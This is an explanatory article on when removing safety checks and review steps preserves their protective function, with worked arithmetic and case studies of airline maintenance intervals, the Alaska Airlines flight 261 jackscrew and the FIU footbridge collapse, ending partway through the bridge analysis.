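# Removing Approval and Review Steps: Whether Their Safety Function Is Still Met

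## What a safety check does and how it can be removed

A safety check is a step in which a person or machine examines a piece of work and can stop it from going further. For example, a second pharmacist reads a prescription before the medicine is handed over, an engineer from outside the design team goes through the calculations for a bridge, or a programmer reads a colleague's change before customers get it. Checks like these cost wages and delay work that is mostly sound, so organisations regularly drop them, reduce them or hand them to software. Some of these changes do no harm and others turn out badly, and it is often hard to predict which.

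Much of the difficulty comes from confusing a step with its protective function. The step is the visible procedure, such as a signature, an inspection, a second reading or an approval prompt on a screen. Its protective function is to prevent a particular harm in a particular way. A manager who signs forms without reading them carries out the step without serving its function. An organisation can also remove a step and still prevent the harm. Once a manufacturer fits a plug that goes in only one way round, nobody needs to inspect for plugs put in backwards.

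### One step, several functions

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that people who insist on a human reviewer rarely say what they want the reviewer to do. Their law review article, *Humans in the Loop*, lists nine possible roles for humans in automated decisions, several of which have little to do with accuracy, such as preserving somebody's job. Seven functions matter for safety, and one step may serve several at once.

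The most obvious function of a check is to catch faults, as when a pharmacist sees a dose ten times too high and rings the doctor. A check can also deter careless work, even when it catches nothing. A warehouse packer who knows that the supervisor opens a few boxes will pack all of them properly. A check can also bring a second view from someone who has no list of errors to look for. A friend who reads a letter of complaint may point out that it will offend the one official able to help. Other steps work mostly by forcing a pause. When a banking app makes a customer retype the amount of a large transfer, the customer has ten seconds to consider who really asked for the money.

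A check also leaves a record. A nurse's initials on a medicine chart tell the next nurse that the patient has already had the dose. A signature also fixes responsibility. If one named fitter certifies a boiler, the landlord and the fitter both know who must answer for it. Finally, checking keeps people skilled. A shop assistant who counts the till by hand every evening can still do it when the computer fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models what happens when an automated checker stops working while errors keep arriving. Skill takes time to build, so an organisation cannot wait until the day of the failure to start training people. Deliberate training can prevent the loss of skill by replacing the practice that routine work used to give.

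These functions act at different times, which matters when somebody proposes a substitute. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate control from oversight. Control operates before or during an activity and prevents failures. Oversight comes afterwards, or sits at the level of policy, and works through detection, repair or incentives to do better. One signature can serve both purposes. The pharmacist's power to refuse the prescription is control, while the initials that let an investigator trace the error a month later are part of oversight. An organisation that replaces prior approval with a later audit has therefore exchanged control for oversight, even if the same people do the work. That can be a fair exchange when mistakes, unlike a bridge collapse, can be reversed. Manheim and Homewood give the example of bank fraud, which a bank sometimes discovers in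 time to reverse the payment.

### Five ways to remove a step

The plainest way to remove a safety check is to abolish the rule and the form that goes with it. Everyone can see that this has happened, so people can at least argue about it.

An organisation may instead perform the step less often. If inspectors visit every year, a fault that appears at a random time exists for an average of six months before they can find it. Visiting every two years raises that average to a year. Whether the extra six months matter depends on how fast that kind of fault gets worse.

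Narrowing the scope keeps the step for some items and exempts the rest. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a proposal for organising human approval of work done by language models, gives a typical example. A software change skips human review if it touches only files on a fixed list, such as documentation, and passes every automatic test. A similar rule for translation exempts short passages from low-risk sources if they pass checks of terminology and structure. The danger is that people extend the exemption to cases the automatic tests do not cover. A documentation page may contain commands that readers copy straight into their computers, and a spelling checker will not detect a command that deletes files.

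Automating an approval or review step keeps the step but has a machine perform it. The machine may catch more or fewer faults than the person did, and it will probably miss different ones. Automation can also remove several of the step's other functions, because a program does not bear responsibility and the people it replaces stop practising. Buyers tend to assume that the machine will pass unusual cases to a human, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warns in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* that a system may register high uncertainty and still have no mechanism for handing the decision over.

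The last way is to keep the step as a nominal check, which people still carry out although it no longer performs its function. Manheim and Homewood describe employees whose job is to approve whatever the computer has already decided, which gives "a veneer of human oversight" to an automatic process. Habit can produce the same result without anyone intending it, and so can a lack of authority. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. A nominal check is arguably worse than openly abolishing the step, because the organisation still pays for it and everyone at later stages still relies on it.

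### The arithmetic of removal

Suppose that N items pass through a process and a share p of them contain a fault. The check stops a share c of the faults that reach it, which is its catch rate. Later safeguards, meaning anything after the check that can still stop a fault or limit its harm, stop a share d of what gets past. With the check in place, N·p·(1−c)·(1−d) faults end up doing harm. Without it, the number is N·p·(1−d). Removal therefore adds

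N · p · c · (1−d)

unstopped faults. Take 10,000 items, a fault share of 1%, a catch rate of 60% and later safeguards that stop half of the remainder.

| Situation | Faults present | Stopped by the check | Stopped later | Unstopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check in place | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Check removed | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Check removed and fault share rises to 1.5% | 150 | 0 | 75 | 75 |

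Removing the check raises the harm from 20 to 50. The bottom row also includes the loss of deterrence. People who know that nobody will check their work are a little less careful, so the fault share rises by half a percentage point and the harm reaches 75. An organisation that counted only the faults the check used to catch would forecast 50. Some people instead take more care when they know that nobody else will catch their mistakes, so the fault share could also fall. But it would have to fall from 1% to 0.4% to keep the harm at 20, and an organisation would need good evidence to show that it had.

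The same calculation shows why narrowing a check to the riskier items often works better than thinning it out to a random sample. If the organisation checks a random half of the items, harm rises from 20 to 35. If it exempts the safer half, and that half contains only a tenth of the faults, harm rises to 23 for the same saving in labour. This advantage depends on the organisation correctly identifying the safer half.

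The formula counts faults without weighting them by severity. The value of d may also change after the check is removed, because 100 faults then reach the later safeguards instead of 40, and people who coped with 40 may not cope with 100.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

A check's approval rate does not show what share of faults it catches, although managers who want to drop a check often point out that it hardly ever rejects anything. In the example above, a check that stops 60 of the 100 faulty items and nothing else has a catch rate of 60% and approves 9,940 of the 10,000 items, or 99.4%. A perfect check would approve 99%. A reviewer who rejected 60 items at random would also approve 99.4%, but would catch only 0.6% of the faults on average.

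To tell these apart, somebody has to find out what happened to the faults. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), on software that reads financial paperwork, proposes recording four outcomes separately: errors the reviewer corrects, errors the reviewer accepts, correct results the reviewer needlessly changes, and doubtful cases sent to someone else. Only the first two bear on the catch rate. The amount of work that passes through a check does not show how well it catches faults. Some companies report large volumes of AI-written code behind human reviewers, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that these figures do not show how closely anyone read the code or whether the review changed any decision. The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to insert known faults and count how many the reviewers find.

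The error rate in the finished output can also mislead, because a check can catch most errors and still leave a high error rate behind. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud, charge people with it and begin taking their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these automatic accusations to be wrong. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44% were wrong, which was still dreadful for the people accused. But suppose both groups of cases started with the same mix of true and false accusations, and the reviewers let every true one through. Going from 93 wrong for every 7 right to 44 wrong for every 56 right would mean that the reviewers had rejected about 94% of the false accusations. The two groups may well have differed from the start, so 94% is not an estimate of the real catch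 rate.

A very good check may also catch little because it deters the behavior it was meant to catch. A commenter on *The problem with Chesterton's fence*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, compares this to door locks, which seem unnecessary because the householder never sees the thief who tried the handle and went away.

### When two checks are better than one

Multiplying the miss rates of two checks gives the share of faults that get past both only if the checks are independent, meaning that they fail for different reasons and so tend to miss different faults. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1%. If both miss exactly the same faults, the pair misses 10% and the second check adds nothing.

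Most real pairs lie somewhere between. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general rule for a builder who makes a flaw and a verifier who fails to notice it, and the same algebra covers two checks in a row:

joint miss rate = (miss rate of A × miss rate of B) + covariance

The covariance measures how far the faults that are hard for A are also hard for B. For example, if 90% of faults are easy and each check misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each check misses 55% of them, then each check misses 10% of faults overall. Even if the two checkers never confer, 3.25% of faults get past both, more than three times the 1% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates.

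A 1986 experiment provides good evidence that this happens. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written separately from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes in the same hard places. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) adds, from later research, that several versions can still improve reliability without being fully independent. The example shows this, since 3.25% is much better than 10%. Two deliberately different methods can in principle do even better than 1% if each is strong where the other is weak.

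An organisation chart does not reliably show whether a reviewer is independent of the designer. Reviewers may work for another firm, with different managers and a separate budget, and still use the same textbook or software as the designer. Independence is also lost when the second checker sees the first verdict. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly.

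When two checks overlap, the pair protects less than people believe, and removing one reduces protection by less than they fear. The formula should use as d the share of faults caught by this check that later safeguards would also stop. A later safeguard may have an excellent overall record and still miss those particular faults.

### Chesterton's fence

The best-known argument for caution comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton, in a passage that the Society of G.K. Chesterton traces to the chapter "The Drift from Domesticity" in his 1929 book *The Thing*. Chesterton imagines a fence or gate across a road. A modern reformer says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." A more intelligent reformer refuses and tells him to go away and think. Once he can say what the fence is for, he may get permission to destroy it. Despite the passage's conservative reputation, Chesterton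 also allows that a person who knows an institution's history may rightly conclude that its purposes were bad, have become bad, or are no longer served. Econlib's *Misusing Chesterton's Fence* argues that critics who have studied how a regulation arose have already met Chesterton's condition.

The usual reply is that the rule favours whatever exists, because it puts the whole burden of proof on the person who wants to remove something. *The problem with Chesterton's fence* argues that modern democracies have a long-established practice of taking down old fences, that this practice has a decent record, and that by Chesterton's own logic nobody should interfere with it without understanding it. The post acknowledges that its evidence for this record is informal. Commenters also object that its examples, such as the founding of Britain's National Health Service, followed years of argument and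 so were hardly thoughtless removals.

A stronger form of the reply is that a fence whose purpose is unknown may be too expensive to keep. *Never tear down a fence until you know why it was erected*, a set of personal notes, imagines a woman who paints a road pink and dies without telling anyone why. Nobody can now learn her reason, so Chesterton's rule, read literally, would keep the road pink forever. The notes suggest weighing the upkeep instead, which would mean keeping a mysterious fence that costs nothing but reconsidering one that costs a million a year. For a safety check, the upkeep includes delay. In the worked example, leaving deterrence aside, 10,000 checks prevent 30 harmful faults, or one for every 333 checks, and 9,900 sound items wait in the queue along with the faulty ones. That delay is worthwhile if the fault would bring down an aircraft, but not if it would only misprint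 a leaflet.

Unlike with Chesterton's fence, people can often measure what a safety check stops today even when they have forgotten why it began. Rare disasters are the exception, because a check against something that happens once in thirty years may catch nothing during a person's whole career. In that case, most of the evidence about whether the check is needed comes from its history.

Three questions follow for any check that somebody proposes to remove, or has removed already:

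- Does the hazard persist? New materials or a new design may have ended it, and the fault share may also change once the check has gone.
- Did the step stop it? The catch rate answers this, and the approval rate does not.
- Does anything else stop it now? A substitute counts only if it works on the faults that the old check caught, and acts before the harm is past repair.

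## Which aircraft maintenance checks could be dropped

In the 1950s airlines removed working components from their aircraft at fixed ages, took them apart, renewed whatever looked worn and put them back. Hardly anyone doubted that these overhauls prevented failures, and the only open question was what the age limits should be. Because mechanical parts wear out, people expected a freshly renewed part to be safer than an old one, and more frequent renewal to make it safer still.

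Nowlan and Heap (1978), in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, describe how airline failure records contradicted that belief. Both men worked for United Airlines, and the US Department of Defense sponsored their book as a guide to maintaining military equipment. By the late 1950s maintenance had become expensive enough for airlines to study their own failure records. They found that for many components the likelihood of failure did not rise with age, so no age limit, however short, could reduce it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, had also found that certain engines kept failing at much the same rate however the airlines changed the overhaul schedule. The FAA and the airlines set up a joint task force in 1960. A year later it reported that reliability and the control of overhaul times were "not necessarily directly associated topics".

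### Why replacing old parts often fails to help

Nowlan and Heap plotted curves of how likely a part that has survived to a given age is to fail in the next period of flying. Whether an overhaul helps depends on the shape of the curve.

Suppose that a fuel pump has a 1% chance of failing in any 1,000 hours, whether it is new or ten years old. An airline that replaces its pumps every 5,000 hours will spend more on pumps and still see 1% of them fail per 1,000 hours. Now suppose that manufacturing defects and fitting errors raise the chance to 3% in the first 1,000 hours, after which it settles at 1%. Replacement every 5,000 hours then gives an average of about 1.4%, because each new pump goes through the riskier early period. The airline would have fewer failures if it stopped replacing working pumps on a schedule. Replacing parts by age reduces failures only when older parts are more likely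 to fail, as tyres are once their tread has worn away.

Nowlan and Heap associate the upward turn with simple items, which can fail in only one or a few ways, so their failures cluster around a typical age. An engine can fail in many ways, each with its own typical age, so its overall failure rate stays nearly level as it ages. A complex item with one dominant way of failing is an exception. So is a single critical part inside a complex machine, for which a strict age limit may be essential.

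Aircraft design had also made failures less dangerous, because designers had given most essential functions a backup. If one hydraulic system fails and another can still move the controls, the airline has a repair bill and perhaps a late departure. An overhaul that prevented such a failure would only save money, so the airline could reasonably judge it by whether it saved more than it cost.

### How to decide which tasks to keep

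Nowlan and Heap turned these findings into a decision procedure, reliability-centred maintenance. A team of engineers works through the aircraft item by item:

1. The team establishes what the item does, and whether losing it could endanger the aircraft or cost a great deal of money. Items that could do neither get no further study, unless their failure would go unseen.
2. It lists the ways in which the item can fail, and looks for early signs, such as a small crack.
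3. It asks whether the crew would notice the failure. Pilots notice when an engine stops. They do not notice that a fire detector has died, because a dead detector and a working one are both silent until there is a fire. Hidden failures like this always call for scheduled maintenance, since otherwise the crew may learn of the first failure only when a second one makes it dangerous.
4. It works out what the failure would cause, which may be danger, disrupted flights or just the price of a repair.
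5. It looks for a maintenance task that is both applicable and effective.

A maintenance task is applicable if it suits the way the item fails. An age limit, for instance, is applicable only to something that wears out. A task is effective if it reduces the risk to an acceptable level where lives are at stake, or costs less than the failures it prevents where only money is at stake. Mechanics can inspect an item for signs of coming failure, overhaul or discard it at a set age, or test whether a hidden failure has already happened. If none of these tasks works and the failure would be dangerous, the designers have to change the item. If the failure would only be expensive, the airline lets the item run until it breaks.

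Much of the information the team needs does not exist when an aircraft is new. Where information is missing, the team chooses the answer that best protects the aircraft, and it starts with short intervals between checks. Mechanics then examine parts from aircraft in service, including parts that have not failed, and the airline lengthens an interval when the condition of the parts justifies it. Nowlan and Heap call this age exploration.

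Scheduled maintenance fell sharply. The first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8, drawn up in the old way, scheduled 339 items for overhaul. The programme for the later DC-10, drawn up with a forerunner of the full procedure, scheduled seven. Turbine engines were among the items removed, which cut the stock of spare engines by more than half. Structural inspections also took much less work. Under the old policies, the DC-8 needed over 4 million man-hours of work before the interval between major inspections could reach 20,000 hours. United reached the same interval on the larger and more complex Boeing 747 with 66,000 man-hours.

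These comparisons are between different aircraft, so newer design may account for part of the difference. The programmes also replaced many overhauls with inspections, and an engine with no fixed overhaul date still goes to the workshop when an inspector finds something wrong. Nowlan and Heap, whose own airline helped create the method they describe, write that reliability did not fall and that a better understanding of failure had improved it. Another argument for dropping the overhauls is that an age limit on a part protects no one if the part's failure rate does not depend on its age.

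### What the jackscrew did on flight 261

On 31 January 2000, Alaska Airlines flight 261, a McDonnell Douglas MD-83, crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, traced the crash to a worn nut.

The horizontal stabilizer of an MD-83 is the small wing, about 40 feet across, on top of the tail fin. Hinges hold it at the back, and at the front a single steel screw runs down through a nut attached to the fin. Motors turn the screw to raise or lower the front edge of the stabilizer, which tips the aircraft's nose down or up. This assembly, called the jackscrew, both adjusts the stabilizer and holds its front end in place. The designers made the nut from a softer metal than the screw so that its threads would take nearly all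 the wear. On flight 261 the worn threads sheared off and the stabilizer jammed. When the jam released, the screw pulled up through the nut and the aircraft dived. The crew recovered, but the remaining parts failed about ten minutes later.

Two maintenance tasks protected the threads. Greasing them slowed the wear, and in the NTSB's laboratory tests dry metal wore roughly ten times as fast as greased metal. The end-play check measured the wear that still occurred. A mechanic pulled on the stabilizer with a special tool and measured how far the screw moved inside the nut. A new assembly has between 0.003 and 0.010 inch of this slack, and mechanics had to replace any assembly with more than 0.040 inch.

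The reason for the end-play check was known. The DC-9, from which the MD-80 series descends, entered service in 1965 without any regular inspection for wear because its makers expected the jackscrew nut to last 30,000 hours. Within about a year, airlines were finding nuts that had worn about six times faster than predicted, so Douglas introduced the check. The manufacturer reminded operators in 1984 and 1991 to grease the jackscrew every 600 hours, and Alaska Airlines' maintenance department had a copy of the 1991 letter.

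### How both intervals grew

The table gives the intervals in flight hours. Where the airline set an interval in months, the NTSB estimated the hours from how much the aircraft were flying when the airline made the change.

| Schedule | Greasing | End-play check |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska Airlines, 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 26 months (about 6,400) |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 26 months |
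| 1994 | 1,600 | 26 months |
| 1996 | 8 months (about 2,550) | 30 months (about 9,550) |
| After the accident | 650 | 2,000 |
| Manufacturer's older advice | 600 to 900 | 7,000, or 30 months if sooner |
| Manufacturer's advice from 1996 | 3,600, or 15 months if sooner | 7,200, or 30 months if sooner |

The greasing interval grew fivefold in nine years, and the end-play interval nearly doubled between 1985 and 1996. Wear depends on how much an aircraft flies, but Alaska Airlines was the only American carrier to set these two intervals in months without a limit on flight hours. This made part of the growth easy to overlook. When the end-play interval went from 26 months to 30, an increase of 15%, the flight hours between checks rose by about half because the airline was also flying its aircraft more each month.

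The NTSB could not establish what evidence, if any, the airline had offered for extending the greasing interval in 1988, 1991 and 1994, or the end-play check interval in 1988. The airline did offer evidence for extending both intervals in 1996.

For the greasing, it cited the manufacturer's new figure of 3,600 hours. That figure came from a review in which a committee of manufacturers, airlines and the FAA moved a whole package of tasks to a longer interval. The committee's FAA chairman testified that reliability data supported the change, but that nobody had analysed the tasks in the package one by one. The committee did not consider the earlier advice of 600 to 900 hours or consult Boeing's design engineers, who did not know that the interval had changed.

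For the end-play check, Alaska Airlines reviewed the faults that mechanics had recorded on five of its just over 40 aircraft during C checks, the major inspections to which the end-play check was tied. The review led the airline to keep two other greasing tasks on shorter intervals because the records showed trouble with them. The records showed no such trouble with the jackscrew, but they could not have revealed much about it. Before the accident, no rule required mechanics to write down an end-play reading that was within the limit, so a nut at 0.039 inch could look the same in the records as a new one.

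### Why the two extensions made each other worse

The wear between two end-play checks equals the wear rate multiplied by the hours between them. Poor greasing increases the wear rate, and its effect multiplies with that of a longer interval.

A nut might just pass a check with 0.040 inch of slack, then run without grease and wear at 0.010 inch per 1,000 hours, ten times the rate the designers expected. On the 1985 schedule, the next check comes after 5,000 hours, when the slack would be about 0.090 inch. That is far over the limit, but the threads still hold and the mechanic replaces the nut. On the 1996 schedule, the next check comes after 9,550 hours, when the slack would be about 0.136 inch. The NTSB calculated that the threads start to slip over one another at about 0.093 inch of wear, so this nut would fail before anyone measured it again. Real wear is less regular, but the example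 shows the scale of the change.

A longer greasing interval also makes one missed greasing more serious. If mechanics grease the screw every 500 hours, a single omission leaves 1,000 hours between applications, but if the interval is 2,550 hours, it leaves 5,100. The NTSB accepted that properly applied grease lasted the full eight months, since most of the airline's nuts wore normally, but the extension removed room for mistakes.

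Mechanics made mistakes. The one who last greased the jackscrew, in September 1999, thought the job took about an hour, but Boeing estimated four and a half. When investigators asked how he judged whether he was doing it properly and when to stop pumping, he answered, "I don't." The job was also awkward because a hand pushed through the access panel blocked the view of the screw. No inspector had to check the result. Investigators found no effective grease on the working part of the screw and concluded that mechanics had missed or botched more than one greasing. At least some of the time, then, the greasing was a nominal check that was signed for in the records but left the threads unprotected.

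The last end-play check, in September 1997, came close to preventing the accident. The first reading was 0.040 inch, and a mechanic and an inspector planned to replace the nut. The inspector later explained that this was right on the edge, with "another two years before you're going to check it again". Three days later, another shift repeated the test five times, got 0.033, and returned the aircraft to service. The rules allowed both readings. But the NTSB found that such measurements could be off by up to 0.030 inch in either direction, so a reading of 0.033 gave little assurance that the nut would last the 9,550 hours until the next check. The aircraft crashed after almost 9,000. If the airline had followed the manufacturer's limit of 7,000 or 7,200 hours between checks, mechanics would have measured the nut again 1,800 to 2,000 hours before the crash.

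The aircraft's two safeguards were not independent. The same airline scheduled both, lengthened both intervals in the same year, and obtained FAA acceptance of both changes without a separate engineering case for either.

### Who was responsible

The NTSB found that the threads failed because Alaska Airlines had not lubricated them enough. It listed both extended intervals, the FAA's approval of them, and the lack of any backup in the design as contributing factors.

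The FAA had also been watching the airline less closely. It introduced a new oversight system in October 1998, and the former chief maintenance inspector for Alaska Airlines testified that the transition left inspectors so little time that "nobody was out there looking at the carrier". In November 1999, less than three months before the crash, an FAA supervisor in Seattle warned in a memorandum that the shortage of inspectors was raising the airline's risk of an accident. After the crash, the FAA found in a special inspection that the airline was not following its own procedures and that its quality control was ineffective.

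Boeing, which had by then merged with McDonnell Douglas and had to answer for the design, argued in its *Submission to the National Transportation Safety Board* (2002) that the jackscrew was safe and met every certification requirement. It blamed a long period without adequate grease, combined with the airline's extended interval between end-play checks. It added that operators who kept to the newer recommended intervals had not returned more jackscrews for excessive wear. That is fair evidence that greasing every 3,600 hours can work when mechanics do it well. But Boeing also argued that a manufacturer may assume airlines will do such tasks properly and on time, and flight 261 shows that a crash can follow when they don't.

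Alaska Airlines could defend its greasing interval, which was well within the manufacturer's latest advice and which the FAA had accepted. Its interval for the end-play check is harder to defend, because it matched the recommended 30 months but far exceeded the recommended flight hours. Some of the airline's representatives disputed that the screw had been dry, saying they had seen or felt something like grease on it just after it was recovered from the sea. The NTSB thought seawater, fuel or hydraulic fluid could have made the screw look shiny.

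The most worrying part may be how each group relied on another. An FAA certification engineer testified that safety analyses did not treat wear as a way the part could fail, because there was no data to quantify it, and that the FAA presumes airlines carry out the required maintenance. The designers had made the nut more than 15 times stronger than necessary when new, and they also relied on mechanics to manage wear. The people who set the mechanics' schedule then lengthened the maintenance intervals without asking the designers.

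### What the airlines had shown before they cut

In both cases, airlines reduced maintenance to save time and money. United and the others stopped overhauling engines at fixed ages after failure records showed that the overhauls were not reducing failures. Where they relied on another protection, such as a second system or an inspection, they could identify it. Alaska Airlines and the FAA had no comparable evidence about the jackscrew.

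It is hard to see how the interval for either task could have been extended so far under Nowlan and Heap's procedure. The nut is a simple item that wears out. Its failure can destroy the aircraft, and the pilots get no warning. Greasing and measuring were both suited to the way it fails, and no other part could perform its function. If the team had doubted that mechanics would do the work reliably, the procedure would have required them to send the part back to the designers. The NTSB reached much the same view, and recommended that the FAA look for a way to prevent the loss of the threads from bringing down the aircraft.

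The airlines could also study engine overhauls by comparing failures with engine age, because engines failed often enough, and harmlessly enough, to provide the data. Analysts cannot safely wait for enough jackscrews to fail, so the evidence has to come from measuring the part's condition in service, which is the purpose of age exploration. The end-play check would have supplied those measurements if mechanics had been keeping them.

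Some poorly supported changes do no harm. In 1997 Alaska Airlines began using a different grease on the jackscrew without completing its own approval process. The manufacturer had told the airline to watch for problems, but it did not collect specific data on the new grease's performance. Later tests found that the new grease protected the metal at least as well as the old one, which the airline could not have known when it made the change.

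### How airlines set and extend intervals

The committee that lengthened the greasing interval used MSG-3, a method named after the industry's Maintenance Steering Group. MSG-3 dates from 1980 and, like Nowlan and Heap's procedure, starts from the consequences of failure. A revised version is still the usual basis for a new airliner's maintenance programme. The method was sound, but it did not protect the jackscrew because the committee changed the interval for a whole package of tasks without applying the method to each one.

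Under the system the NTSB described in 2002, working groups of manufacturers and airlines propose the initial tasks and intervals for a new aircraft, and the FAA approves them. Each airline then builds its own programme from these and adjusts it with experience. Alaska Airlines' rules let it lengthen many intervals by up to 10% without asking the FAA first, as long as it kept the supporting data available. Each extension was calculated from the current interval, so seven extensions of 10% would nearly double it. Larger extensions generally needed approval from the FAA inspectors assigned to the airline. The inspectors could not relax certain limits, including any the FAA had imposed by formal safety order.

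After the crash, the FAA issued such an order for both jackscrew tasks, requiring greasing every 650 hours and an end-play check every 2,000. For other critical parts, the NTSB recommended that before changing a task's interval, airlines supply technical data for that task and get written agreement from both the local inspector and the FAA's certification engineers. A later section describes this kind of formal review.

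The NTSB also wanted the end-play interval to allow at least two chances to find excessive wear before the nut could fail, and doubted that 2,000 hours was short enough. Blasting grit had got into a jackscrew on a Hawaiian Airlines DC-9, and the nut had worn about 15 times faster than expected. A nut that barely passed inspection and then wore at that rate would have about 0.069 inch of slack at the next check. If a mechanic missed that check or misread the gauge, the slack would reach about 0.099 inch by the following check, and the threads would be close to giving way.

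## The Florida bridge whose independent review was cut down

Alaska Airlines kept greasing and measuring its jackscrews, but less often. For a footbridge in Miami, an engineering firm carried out the required safety review once and signed for it, but left out the joint that later broke. On 15 March 2018 the unfinished bridge fell onto a busy road, killing six people and injuring ten.

Florida International University (FIU) wanted the bridge to carry people over an eight-lane highway that divides its campus. It hired a builder, MCM, which hired FIGG Bridge Engineers to design the bridge. FIGG then hired another firm, Louis Berger, to review the design. The Florida Department of Transportation (FDOT) supervised the project because it used federal money.

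### Why Florida wanted a second firm

FDOT requires an outside review of bridges that use unusual forms or methods, which it calls category 2 structures. The FIU bridge qualified because it used post-tensioned concrete, in which tightened steel rods or cables squeeze the concrete, and techniques with less than five years of use in Florida. It was a truss, a frame of straight members joined in triangles. Most truss bridges are steel and have two parallel trusses, but this one had a single row of concrete members down the middle, so the whole span would fall if one member failed. The NTSB found no other bridge like it, according to its accident report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019).

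FDOT's manual called for "a comprehensive, thorough independent verification of the original work", not just a read-through of the designer's calculations. The reviewer had to use different software and separate methods, which reduced the chance of repeating the designer's mistakes. The reviewing firm could have no other part in the project. It also needed state approval for complex concrete bridges, and that approval required at least three licensed engineers with five years' experience of such bridges.

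FDOT's staff also commented on the plans, but FDOT told the NTSB that this was "a high-level review only", without calculations. The independent review was therefore the only step where the rules required someone outside FIGG to recalculate the forces.

### How the fee and the time came down

FIGG first planned to have another of its own offices do the review and had not budgeted for an outside firm. In June 2016, FDOT insisted on one. Louis Berger asked for $110,000 and ten weeks, while two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger warned FIGG by email that a lower fee might mean "less effort/value". A day later it accepted $61,000, and it cut its schedule to seven weeks. FIGG and Louis Berger both confirmed that the scope of the work had not changed.

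In practice Louis Berger did less. Its engineer built a computer model of the complete bridge and calculated the forces in the members, but did not check the connections between them or the bridge at each stage of construction. After the collapse he told investigators that he had suggested analysing the connections, but that the budget and time for this "was not agreed upon with the designer". He regarded the construction stages as outside his scope. The NTSB disagreed because the design standards that applied to the review covered those stages. It also found no evidence that anyone had revised the contract.

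Louis Berger has a partial defence. FDOT's manual did not specifically require reviewers to check every connection. When assessing whether a bridge could be built, they were to look only for "fatal flaws in design approach", though a joint that cannot hold up the bridge is surely a fatal flaw.

The price of the review fell by 45%, and nobody put in writing what would be left out. A lower fee doesn't always mean a worse review, since another firm may work more efficiently. But if Louis Berger had told FIU and FDOT that it was not checking the joints, they could have hired another firm or paid the extra $49,000, on a project with an $11.4 million federal grant.

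The way FIU arranged payment made such a conversation less likely. Its rules required the design and construction team to pay for the review, so FIGG chose the person who would check its work and negotiated the extent of the review, the price and the deadline with him. The NTSB did not find that FIGG wanted a poor review, and a designer has good reason to want mistakes found early. But a more thorough review would take the team more time and money, while much of the benefit would go to FIU and the drivers below.

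### How the review passed anyway

Louis Berger did not have the state approval it needed. FDOT had turned down the firm's application in 2013 because the firm's engineers had not shown enough experience, but FDOT's website mistakenly listed the firm as approved. Louis Berger cited the website to FIGG, which did not ask for the official approval letter. FDOT did not compare the firm's certificates with its own records.

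FDOT also gave up a chance to notice the problem. Its manual required a certificate and a list of the reviewer's comments when the plans were 90% complete, but FDOT let FIGG submit the plans for the main structure without either. In February 2017 Louis Berger signed and sealed the final certificate, which stated that an independent review had verified the plans and that the plans met state and federal requirements.

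The joints were checked in name only. The reviewer had done real work with different software and might have caught a mistake in the size of a member. But he would have caught no faults in the joints, and nobody could tell this from the certificate. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, also investigated. According to the construction magazine ENR, OSHA noted that none of FIGG, FIU and FDOT had asked why Louis Berger had not checked the intermediate stage.

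### What was wrong with the joint

At the north end, the last sloping member of the truss met the deck at about 32 degrees. It carried much of the span's weight towards the pier, so it pushed both down on the deck and outwards, like the foot of a ladder leaning against a wall. Because the angle was shallow, the outward push was about 1.6 times the downward force.

The builders had poured the member's concrete onto deck concrete that had already hardened, which left a seam where the two could slip. Friction and steel bars through the joint had to stop the member from sliding off the end.

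After the collapse, engineers at the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) recalculated the joint. The figures are in thousands of pounds of force.

| | FIGG's design | FHWA's check |
|---|---|---|
| Outward push on the joint | 978 | 1,806 to 1,846 |
| Resistance of the joint | 1,369 | 1,130 |

By FIGG's figures, the joint was 40% stronger than necessary, but by the FHWA's, it had little more than 60% of the required strength. Both sets of figures include safety margins, so a joint that falls short of the required strength breaks the design rules but will not necessarily collapse.

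One of FIGG's two mistakes was to underestimate the push by using results from the wrong computer models. Another of its models, of the complete bridge, gave a push of about 2,000, and the NTSB could not establish why FIGG had not used it.

FIGG also overestimated the friction. Designers normally assume a load is heavier than expected where it does harm and lighter where it helps. The bridge's weight did both at this joint, pushing the member outwards and pressing the two surfaces together. FIGG raised the weight by 25% even when calculating how much it helped. It also counted temporary loads, such as pedestrians, as helping to hold the joint together.

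As a result, FIGG specified 4.8 square inches of steel across the joint, about 13 square inches less than the FHWA estimated it needed. Two of the eight main bars were also placed where the crack could pass around them.

### Why a check of the finished bridge missed it

Louis Berger modeled the completed bridge, with a tower at the north end of the main span and a second span beyond it. The tower and second span would have taken most of the outward push. When the bridge fell, the builders had added neither, and the main span stood alone on two piers with only the end of the deck beyond the joint. Similarly, a stone arch can stand for centuries once complete but needs support during construction.

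Calculating the forces in the members could not reveal the fault either, because this calculation can show that a member is strong enough to carry its load but assumes that the joint at its end will hold.

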